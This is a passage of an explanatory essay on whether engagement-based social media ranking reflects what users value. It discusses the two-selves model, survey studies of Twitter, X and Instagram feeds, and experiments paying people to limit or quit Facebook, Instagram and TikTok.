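|---|---|---|
| Popular items only | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| One of each for three visits, then whatever suits the user | 4,497 | 12,673 |
| Whatever suits the user, from the start | 4,510 | 12,700 |

A platform that counts picks would slightly prefer to show only popular items, and so would never find out who the fans are. Experimenting for three visits would lose it three picks but raise the total value by 41 per cent. Besbes and colleagues recommend a policy of this kind, which starts with a mix of popular and niche items. They find that it comes close to maximizing both utility and engagement, provided the platform gives enough weight to later visits.

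The loss occurs because a pick worth 2 and a pick worth 10 both count as one pick. Experimenting more is part of the remedy, and it is much easier than working out which of a person's selves controls their behavior.

### Whether the reflective self is the true one

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without arguing for it at length, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and their result depends on this assumption. Suppose we also count the pleasure of watching on impulse, g per item. Each item watched on impulse then reduces the feed's value by W − g instead of W. If g is 0.5, the moreish feed is worth 5 instead of 0, which is still worse than the original feed. If g is 1.2, it is worth 12, and the platform was right to introduce it. The question is whether the pleasure of watching on impulse is worth more than whatever else the person would have done.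 It may be for someone unwinding after a miserable shift, but it probably isn't for someone who has to get up at six.

Some psychologists doubt that there are two selves. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, favour an account in which a person makes a single calculation at each moment, weighing the expected reward, the effort and the value of the alternatives. People often choose the feed because its reward is immediate and it takes almost no effort. Kleinberg and colleagues say they don't rely on any particular psychology, so p could be the chance that this calculation favours one more item. The formulas would stay the same, but ignoring what the person wanted in the moment would be harder to justify.

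Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, avoid the issue by giving each item two properties instead of giving each person two selves. Enrichment is whatever the user really wants to maximise, and temptation is the item's immediate pull. Users pick the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6:

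| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Boat compilation | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Game on the same phone | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |

The user picks the boats if the platform offers both videos but watches the lecture if it is the only one offered, so adding the boats reduces the user's enrichment by 7 units. But if the game's temptation were 7, the game would score 4.6, and a user offered only the lecture would leave to play it. The boats would then be the better recommendation. A platform can't choose well without some idea of what the user would otherwise do. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

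### Independent items and users who know themselves

In the basic model, each item is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so a user who is still interested after 50 items is as likely to want another as after five. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which value falls steadily from one item to the next. Suppose the first item is worth 2 and each later one is worth 10 per cent less than the one before, with W still at 1. Without moreishness, the user stops after seven items. At p = 0.8, a user who knows how hard it will be to stop starts trying to leave after four, but stays for eight on average. Sessions no longer lengthen smoothly as p rises, because the user plans to stop earlier and earlier. Past p = 10/11, the user still quits altogether.

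*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as running down with extended use, so that one long session affects the next. Breaks can therefore sustain long-run engagement, whereas in the two-selves model they can only shorten sessions. Neither model accounts for the feed changing people's tastes.

The most important assumption is probably that users can accurately predict what a visit will be worth to them, even if they don't know p and q. Suppose p is really 0.95 and a user believes it is 0.5. The user expects 11 items and a utility of 9, but gets 29 items and a utility of −9. If the user blames each bad night on tiredness and never revises the estimate, they will keep coming back. Nobody quits, and the platform does best by its own measure while leaving the user worse off than if the app didn't exist. Sudden quitting is the more hopeful prediction because it at least gives the platform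 a signal. Field experiments can test how well people foresee their own use.

### Data that could tell the feeds apart

A platform could survey people after sessions of different lengths. A 50-item session is worth 50 on average on the feed with the longer span, where the reflective self wanted every item, but about −3 on the moreish feed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that, among long enough sessions, utility rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. This is because whichever self is slower to stop is probably responsible for a very long session.

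Asking people how long they meant to stay is more direct, because the gap between intended and actual length is p / (1 − p) items on average. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and collected surveys after 1,445 of their social media sessions. Regret correlated at 0.48 with how far a session overran the person's intention, but at only 0.20 with its length. When the researchers put both into one statistical model, the effect of length fell by half and the effect of overrunning hardly changed. Regret was also higher between midnight and 10 a.m., even for sessions of the same length, as expected if W is higher when the alternative is sleep.

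These results fit the two-selves model well, but people reported the overrun and the regret in the same short survey. Someone annoyed about a session may decide afterwards that they never meant to stay so long. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against aiming to minimise regret. A user who never opens the app has no regrets, and in the example where moreishness also raised value, the best feed still kept the user for about two items too many.

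The number of people who keep coming back is also informative, and platforms already have it. Suppose users' alternatives differ, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, while v is 2 and q is 0.9.

| p | Average session among those who come | Share of users who come | Items per registered user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 per cent | 10 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 93 per cent | 13 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 55 per cent | 10.5 |
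| 0.95 | 29 | 19 per cent | 5.5 |

People with better alternatives quit first, so even though each person quits suddenly, the decline across the population looks gradual. A platform that measures only the sessions that take place would see steady progress from the top of the table to the bottom. The users who remain at the bottom of the table have the longest sessions and the worst alternatives.

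A platform can also interrupt people. A break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so it should make little difference to users who are still interested. On the moreish feed, half of all items come after the user has lost interest, so a break at a random point would end about half of the sessions it interrupted. Autoplay removes chances to leave. If switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

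*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) tested one such change. According to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, the 76 participants were already moderate to heavy users, and half of them turned autoplay off. That half took about 24 seconds longer between videos, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter on average. The time between sessions didn't change, so they don't seem to have come back sooner to make up for it. Such a large effect from a short delay suggests that many viewers had little reason to continue. But the viewing times don't show whether they were glad to have stopped, and before the study participants generally felt in control of their time on Netflix.

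Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people return. They object that users in the two-selves model either come or stay away, whereas real people come more or less often. In their own model, every session raises the chance of another visit through moreishness, whose effect fades quickly, and through utility, whose effect lasts longer. In their simulations, the effect of moreishness falls to 2 per cent of its initial size in the time the effect of utility takes to fall to 37 per cent. They prove that a platform can use the timing of visits to separate the two if their effects fade at different rates, given enough data and some technical conditions.

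If the rates are the same, the method can't distinguish utility from moreishness, and its estimates of what the user values become very poor. The researchers, who work at Meta, tested it only on simulated data and left out long-term addictive behaviour. That omission is a serious gap because a strong habit could bring someone back for months even if the visits aren't worthwhile. The method would also undervalue a repair guide that works so well the viewer has no reason to return.

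## What people say about the content they engage with

The two-selves model shows how engagement could diverge from what people value, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers, mostly studying social media and news, have asked people about the posts a platform picked for them. They find that people want the posts chosen by engagement-based ranking about as much as posts from a much simpler feed, though the ranking does worse on political posts and posts that people argue with.

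### Rating tweets from two feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who could each complete a half-hour survey up to four times. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in a random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. The researchers scored a yes as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and a no as −1.

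Both feeds averaged about 0.5. The ranked tweets scored 0.023 higher, equivalent to about two in every 100 tweets moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Milli and colleagues report this as 0.06 standard deviations. About a quarter of the tweets appeared in both feeds, which reduced the difference between the averages. Without them, the difference would be roughly 0.03, still small.

Ranking has a clearer effect on behaviour. Twitter's internal tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement. An analyst with only the engagement data would conclude that the ranked feed was better for users. Users' ratings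 also favoured it, but only slightly.

Engagement may still be a useful guide to what people want. A chronological feed is a fairly demanding comparison, because every tweet in it comes from an account the person chose to follow. A ranking unrelated to people's preferences could have done much worse. Milli and colleagues tested the tweets that Twitter's model had picked and did not record which ones participants would have clicked on, so some of the picks may have been bad predictions of engagement as well as of preference.

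### Political tweets

The ranked feed did worse than the chronological feed on tweets that participants considered to be about a political or social issue. Its political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower, or 0.065 points, which is equivalent to six or seven in every 100 dropping from "yes" to "indifferent".

Readers also judged the people who wrote the ranked political tweets to be angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, and felt angrier themselves by 0.37. Across all topics, the ranked tweets made readers feel slightly more of every emotion the researchers asked about, including happiness, so the ranking seems to favour strong emotion in general, which in politics was mostly anger. Milli and colleagues think this may explain the low ratings. They cite a survey in which American adults said that platforms amplify hostile and emotional content but shouldn't.

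The ranked feed was slightly ahead overall but behind on politics, so it must have done better on everything else. When participants described what the tweets had mainly been about, a third of their answers were politics. If a third of the tweets were political, the ranked feed must have led by roughly 0.07 points on the rest. That is nearly 0.2 standard deviations, about as far ahead as it was behind on politics. The overall result of 0.06 may therefore be an average of two moderate effects in opposite directions, and engagement and stated preference might agree better on a less political platform.

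### Replying to posts one disagrees with

Some kinds of engagement may match what people want better than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied this on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" feed and their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects. The researchers compared these posts with the person's own values, using a standard psychological list of 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism.

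Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while posts X's algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to clash with them. In an article that Stuff reprinted, three of the researchers say X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for people, being dependable or protecting nature.

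The researchers checked whether people simply engage with things they dislike, and found that they mostly don't. The most common response to a post is a like, and people engage with many posts that match their values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but they often went to posts that clashed with people's values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the result, which holds for replies but not for engagement as a whole.

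Replies are the kind of engagement that fits people's values worst, but even a small share of them can have a large effect if the ranking gives them enough weight. If X still used Twitter's published 2023 weights in late 2024 (0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply), and every interaction other than a reply was a like, the 6.8 replies in every 100 interactions would contribute 92 points and the 93.2 likes would contribute 47. Replies would make up two-thirds of the score.

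The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, though it could still be small if the Republican mismatch was very small. The researchers attribute the difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, which pushes the algorithm further in the wrong direction. But Epstein told 404 Media that X may also simply carry more right-wing content, and that he would need more research to find out why the parties differ. The data come from the last weeks before a presidential election, when people probably found more to object to than usual.

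X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied in a post that the algorithm had once favoured replies and no longer did. He agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to enrage them. He said X had recently given replies to friends' posts "a 15x boost", which had cut such posts by an order of magnitude. He appears to mean the bonus in X's published code, which only quadruples a reply's weight. Whichever figure is right, the change supports the researchers' explanation, since a company would have little reason to treat replies to friends differently if all replies meant the same thing.

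The study is weaker evidence about what people want to see. Like the teacher reading the thread about her profession, someone who cares about nature may be glad to have seen a post calling for a local wetland to be drained, because now she can object. Accounts of the study differ on how the researchers measured values. 404 Media and Stanford HAI describe a questionnaire, while the article in Stuff refers to values users expressed in their own posts. Posting is also behaviour, so a comparison with people's posts would be weaker evidence about the gap between what people say and what they do.

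*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to emphasise. A language model then labelled the values in each post, and the researchers reordered the feed to match. The new order was uncorrelated with that of the engagement-based feed. The researchers conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see in their feeds. This is reasonable, but people also have reasons other than values for wanting to see a post. A feed sorted by how funny the posts were might also be uncorrelated with one sorted by values, and people might be very happy with it.

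### Ten coins and one minute

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked Americans aged 18 to 24 to do two short tasks. They first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as a conspiracy page and highly partisan outlets from both sides. They then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among these posts according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed.

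Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more. In the survey, some participants blamed the algorithm for the difference between what they wanted and what they saw. One said that liking a single conspiracy post had led the algorithm to show them many more.

These results come from the 20 people who were interviewed. The researchers had deliberately excluded anyone who didn't show a gap, because they wanted to know how people explain the gap, not whether it exists. The comparison of coins with engagement was therefore bound to show a difference. The recruitment figures are a better guide to how common the gap is, since 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed one.

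Even that figure depends on a generous definition. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that category no more than one coin, yet an even split of ten coins among eight posts gives each only 1.25. The coin task also forced trade-offs, since a coin spent on a conspiracy page could not go to anything else, whereas participants could tap on as many posts as they had time for. Someone with a strong preference for science and a mild curiosity about conspiracies could tap on both and give all their coins to science without being inconsistent.

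Unlike most survey questions, coins measure how strongly people prefer something. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study could only say yes to a tweet, whether they loved it or mildly liked it. If the ranked feed contained one tweet that someone loved and nine that they mildly liked, and the chronological feed contained ten that they mildly liked, both feeds would get a perfect score. The study therefore compares how often people wanted the tweets in each feed, and could miss a large difference in how much they wanted them. This error could favour either feed.

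In the interviews, participants built an ideal feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people, such as an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly generated feeds did. However, that ranking ordered the posts by their popularity on Facebook, with no personalisation, and the participants were choosing for somebody else. They may well have picked what they thought a young voter ought to read, which would not reveal their own preferences.

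### What news readers say they are interested in

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used logs from a mobile news app for the first half of 2026 to compare the categories users had picked as interests with the articles they opened. For 77 per cent of the 698 users with enough data, the category they read most was among their stated interests.

Much of this agreement would occur even without knowing a user's own interests. When Park gave each user somebody else's stated interests, 62 per cent still matched, so using the user's own interests improved the figure by about 15 percentage points. The overlap was probably high because one category drew 69 per cent of all clicks, so anyone who listed it was likely to match.

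Park also looked at whether people's stated interests covered the range of what they read. For each user, he compared the stated categories with the three most-read categories, and divided the number that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in either. If someone lists politics, science and sport, and mostly reads politics, crime and business, the overlap is one in five, or 0.2. The average overlap was 0.228, compared with 0.161 when he used somebody else's stated interests. Among users with at least ten clicks it was 0.31, so part of the mismatch comes from judging people on very few articles.

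The remaining gap does not come only from readers who claim to like science but secretly prefer crime. About 65 per cent of clicks came from headline sections of the app, where users open whatever is in the day's news. Someone can truthfully say they have no interest in earthquakes and still read about one. People may also have interests they never thought to list. In that case, their clicks are better evidence of what they like, and a platform that relied on the list would give them a duller feed.

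The agreement could also arise because some users changed their stated interests to fit what they had been reading. Users could edit their interests at any time, and Park had only the latest version. The logs record only clicks, so the study can show whether people opened the kinds of news they asked for, but not how much they cared about it.

### Instagram's satisfaction scores

Platforms have far better data on this question than outside researchers, but they publish little of it. In September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent when users switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores also fall sharply. He said this happens because companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed, so users miss more of what they would have liked to see (Constantin 2026, *Instagram's head says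 engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

If this is right, engagement and satisfaction agree in an important case. A plausible explanation is that a feed sorted by time gives the most space to whoever posts most often, so a user may miss a post from a friend who posts only twice a month because it went up while the user was asleep. An algorithm trained on engagement can learn that the user always stops for this friend, and put a two-day-old photograph of her baby above the morning's twelve posts from a shoe company, which the user would presumably endorse.

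Constantin objects that Mosseri is warning of less engagement and less time on the app, which is what Australian legislators want. They are considering a bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off, because they think time on the platform is part of the harm. This is a fair reply to Mosseri's claim about engagement and time, but not to his claim that users would be less satisfied, since nobody is trying to bring that about. Constantin also argues that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, so Instagram helped to cause the problem that its ranking now solves. That may be true, but a user who turns ranking off today will still see a lot of brand posts.

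There are reasons to be cautious about Mosseri's claim that people were less satisfied with a chronological feed. He gave a percentage for engagement but not for satisfaction, and he was arguing against a law that would affect his company. The fall in satisfaction is good evidence that ranking helps people if Instagram randomly assigned them to the chronological feed. But if it surveyed people who had chosen to switch, they may have been unhappy to begin with. People may also dislike a new feed for a few weeks before they get used to it.

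Instagram's internal data has conflicted with the company's plans before, which is some reason to take it seriously. In July 2022, after users complained that the app was becoming too much like TikTok, Mosseri first defended the changes in a video. Fortune (2022) reports that he then admitted the data showed users were unhappy, and that Instagram pulled back from the changes. He told the newsletter Platformer that there should be a high bar for showing people posts from accounts they don't follow.

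Many users still say they want a chronological feed. The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) made this point in June, when Mosseri showed new ways for users to choose their topics. The surveys behind the claims that people want a chronological feed and that it makes them less satisfied asked different questions, so the two claims may not conflict.

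| What people judge | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of feed they prefer (YouGov) | Social media in general | Chronological, by 46 per cent to 26 |
| Whether they want tweets like this one (Milli and colleagues) | Twitter, 2023 | Ranked, by 0.06 standard deviations |
| How satisfied they are (Mosseri) | Instagram, 2026 | Ranked, apparently by a lot |

Someone who tells a pollster that they prefer a chronological feed may be expressing a view about control, or about technology companies, and may never have tried one. Rating single tweets avoids this problem but doesn't account for missing posts. If the best post of the day is in neither set of ten, nobody rates either feed lower for leaving it out. A satisfaction score can reflect missed posts if the user notices them, but it also reflects everything else about the app, including the advertisements. All three results could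 be correct. The platforms also differ, since Instagram users follow friends and shops, while many Twitter users follow politics.

### When survey answers mislead

People may give answers that make them look good. A young adult who gives three coins to a fact-checking site may be describing the reader they want to be, or the one they think a researcher would approve of. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia used fictional people in their interviews partly to reduce the pressure to look good.

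It could also explain some of the result on political tweets, if participants felt they ought to disapprove of anger. But their other answers don't fit this very well. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained about as much hostility towards the person's political opponents as the ranked feed did. Participants mainly rejected tweets that attacked their own side, whereas people trying to seem fair-minded would probably have rejected attacks on either side.

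Some answers may also have been careless. Participants answered several questions about each tweet, and about 15 per cent of completed surveys failed the attention checks and were excluded. Those who passed may still have been tired by the end. Because the tweets came in random order, tiredness should have affected both feeds equally. The added noise might hide a real difference between the feeds, but is unlikely to have created one.

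Milli and colleagues' participants, who agreed to install a browser extension for $10, were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than frequent Twitter users in a 2020 national survey: 53 per cent were under 35, compared with 33 per cent, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent. If Democrats object to more of what they see, as the later study of X suggests, a more representative sample might have shown a smaller gap on politics.

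Engagement data avoids these problems because it covers everyone who uses the service and records what they do when they aren't trying to impress a researcher. So when a survey and a log disagree, we shouldn't assume that the survey is right. Someone who says they want less celebrity gossip but reads it every evening may be failing to act on a real preference, or may be embarrassed to admit they enjoy it. Experiments in which people give up an app, or pay to limit their use of it, can help distinguish these explanations, because someone who is only embarrassed has no reason to pay. Platforms can also use each kind of data to correct some of the errors in the other.

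### Fewer posts from political opponents

Even if people's answers are sincere, ranking by them can have effects that some would regret. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's ranked feed, and made readers happier. But partisanship fell almost entirely because these feeds dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Readers felt no better about their opponents than after reading the ranked feed.

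Ranking by stated preference showed people more content they agree with than ranking by engagement did, which is surprising because engagement-based ranking is often accused of showing people only what they agree with. Milli and colleagues contrast this result with work on Facebook by Agan and others, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement increased the share of posts from people's own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion without meaning to, and correct for it when asked, but favour their own party deliberately. If so, asking people to reflect removes only some biases.

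The political result may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. There were only about 20 to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia gave participants a deliberately balanced set of posts, and the feeds the participants built were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. But those participants were choosing for somebody else, and people may want more balance for others than for themselves.

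Milli and colleagues also found that they could reduce the problem by changing how they broke ties. An average score of 0.5 means that people said yes to at least half of the tweets, so ten or more were often tied for the top ten places. The original method broke these ties at random. When the researchers favoured less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell a great deal, and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise compared with the other feeds. Everyone still got as many tweets that they had said yes to. This suggests that, at least for these users, a platform could give people what they say they want and also show them fewer attacks.

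### Which content the gap affects

A study on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, found a similar pattern around the 2024 American election. Kellogg Insight, a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports that an engagement-based algorithm amplified emotional and toxic posts. An alternative algorithm that limited the influence of extreme users reduced divisive content, and people enjoyed the platform more. This is consistent with the ratings on Twitter, although enjoyment is not the same as considered judgement.

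All of these studies concern places where people argue about politics. They support the conclusion that people often react to political posts they don't want more of, and that a system which treats those reactions as interest will show people too many of those posts. On Twitter in 2023, this put the ranked feed a few points in a hundred behind on political tweets. For other content, the limited evidence is more favourable to engagement. The ranked feed was probably ahead on non-political tweets, Instagram reports that satisfaction and engagement fall together, and in the brain-scanning study of YouTube videos, people watched more of what they said made them feel good.

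The size of the gap also depends on which behaviour the platform counts. People on X mostly liked posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that didn't. A like on a cake recipe is probably decent evidence that someone wants more recipes, but a furious reply to a senator is better evidence of strong feelings about the senator than of wanting more posts like that.

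## Time limits, breaks and payments to stay away

Economists have run several experiments to test whether people mean it when they say they spend too long on social media. Participants decide in advance, with money at stake, how much they will use an app, if at all.

### Separating habit from self-control

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2020 to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. They tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which the average participant spent 153 minutes a day.

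They wanted to distinguish habit from lack of self-control. An app is habit-forming if using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow, which isn't necessarily bad, since the same is true of practising the guitar. They define a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Without habit, it should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

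To measure self-control, they gave a random 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, yet 78 per cent still had limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks. People who always stopped when they planned to would not need such a tool. App use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

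The bonus is also evidence of how strong people's preference is. If people will give up 56 minutes a day for $2.50 an hour, each of those minutes must be worth less than about 4 cents more to them than a minute of whatever they do instead.

### From 24 minutes to 31 per cent

The researchers' best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. In their model, a person in the moment acts as if each hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than they would have said in advance. The bonus shows how to convert minutes into dollars. Since $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, it would take about $2.68 to cut it by a full hour. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so

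γ = 2.68 × 24.3 / 60 ≈ $1.09 an hour

A charge of $1.09 an hour would therefore have reduced use to the level that people chose in advance.

Habit makes the long-run effect larger. The speed at which the bonus wore off implies that each extra minute a day, if it continues, eventually adds another 0.49 of a minute through habit. That 0.49 adds 0.24 in the same way, and so on, which gives a total of

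24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes

and 48 minutes is 31 per cent of 153.

Allcott and colleagues observed only the first half of this. In the experiment, the effect of the limits shrank slightly over time, whereas under the model it should have grown as people's habits weakened. They acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits. The 16 per cent figure is therefore more reliable than the 31 per cent. The true figure could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that the limits removed the whole self-control problem, and most of the alternative versions they tried gave larger estimates.

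Even if a third of use is due to poor self-control, people lose less than a third of the value. In the model, the loss is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, because the extra minutes are worth only slightly less than whatever would replace them. Participants' choices support this figure, since they gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the loss at about $20 billion a year for the whole United States. It also cites estimates that a single platform brings its American users benefits of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off for having it.

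Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A platform couldn't correct for this by counting 31 per cent fewer minutes for everyone, because that would leave every ranking unchanged.

The two-selves model assumes that people can foresee what a visit will be worth to them. Participants without the bonus or the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by only 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. This is some evidence for the assumption, but people can predict their use correctly and still misjudge how much they will enjoy it.

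### The price of a month without Facebook

Other experiments have paid people to leave a platform altogether. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). Each person then received an offer that didn't depend on their answer. If the offer was at least as high as the price they had named, they were due to leave and receive the full offer. Overstating the price could lose someone a deal they wanted but couldn't raise the offer, so it made sense to answer honestly.

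After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's users, the median price was $100 and the average was $180. For someone who spends an hour a day on Facebook, $100 is about $3.70 an hour. This is unsurprisingly more than the $2.50 that led people to give up so many minutes in the later experiment, because giving up a whole month means losing favourite minutes as well as idle ones.

The researchers then paid $102 to leave to a random group of the 61 per cent of users who had asked for less than that. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They paid some users $150 to leave for six weeks and the rest $25 to leave for only the first week.

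| Platform and year | People analysed | Time away | Payment | Improvement in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,637 | 4 weeks | $102 | 0.09 standard deviations |
| Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 6 weeks | $150 | 0.06 standard deviations |
| Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 6 weeks | $150 | 0.04 standard deviations |

These effects are small. On average, those in the 2020 study were equivalent to about 4 in every 100 people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram effect also did not meet the study's threshold for significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. It was larger among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

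The effects may be small partly because people didn't put down their phones. Phone records from the 2020 study show that all the time people saved by leaving Instagram went to other apps, as did about three-quarters of the time saved by leaving Facebook. The study therefore mostly compares one app with another, and shows little about what would happen if people spent the time outdoors.

It is still odd that people wanted $100 to give something up and then felt slightly better without it. In the 2018 study, about 80 per cent of those who left for four weeks said it had been good for them. Yet they wanted large payments to stay away for another four weeks, though up to 14 per cent less than people who had not left.

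People may want things other than happiness. Those who left Facebook knew less about the news, and some participants relied on the site to organise a charity or to stay in touch with people they would otherwise lose. Someone could reasonably accept feeling slightly worse in return for these benefits.

The prices are also easy to influence. After people learned of the $102 offer, the price they wanted for the following month jumped, and their comments suggest that some had taken $102 as a guide to what leaving was worth. Allcott and colleagues also cite a hypothetical survey by Cass Sunstein, in which the median person would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but would want $59 a month to give it up. A price that depends so much on whether people are buying or selling can't be a very precise measure of how strongly they prefer having Facebook to not having it.

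Some people probably also misjudge what life without Facebook will be like, which could explain the 14 per cent fall. It isn't clear which price better measures how much they value Facebook. After a month away, a person has lost some of the habit, but may also have forgotten what they got from Facebook.

### Paying for everyone to leave

In all of these experiments, a person who left did so while nearly everyone they knew stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; published in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested how much this matters. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram in three situations.

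| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user leaves after other participating students have been asked to leave for payment | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last situation, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, meaning that they used it but would have paid to have it switched off for everyone.

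This can be rational. Suppose a campus where TikTok doesn't exist has a value of zero. The average user would pay $24 to have that campus, so using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 to them. They would need $55 to give up TikTok alone, so being the only one without it must be worth −$79. No user can abolish TikTok by themselves, so each one chooses −$24 over −$79. They would make the same choice after a week to think it over. A time limit wouldn't help, since they aren't using the app more than they planned to.

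A student whose friends arrange everything on Instagram may spend 45 minutes a day there so that she doesn't miss anything. That time is good evidence that she prefers using Instagram to being left out, but not that she prefers a world with Instagram to one without it. Usage data can't show which world she prefers, because she never gets to choose between them.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked users who wished the platform gone why they stayed. The most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 40 per cent of these users on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram. Non-users wanted the platforms gone even more than users did, and including them raised the average payment for a campus-wide shutdown to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

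The researchers had told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up. In the Instagram study, students put the chance of this at about 45 per cent on average, so some may not have taken the question seriously. But those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. The researchers also asked people the same questions about map apps and found that they placed a large positive value on them. This makes it unlikely that the students simply disliked technology companies, though some may have disapproved of TikTok in particular.

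The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The payments had suggested more discontent on TikTok than on Instagram, but when the researchers asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform.

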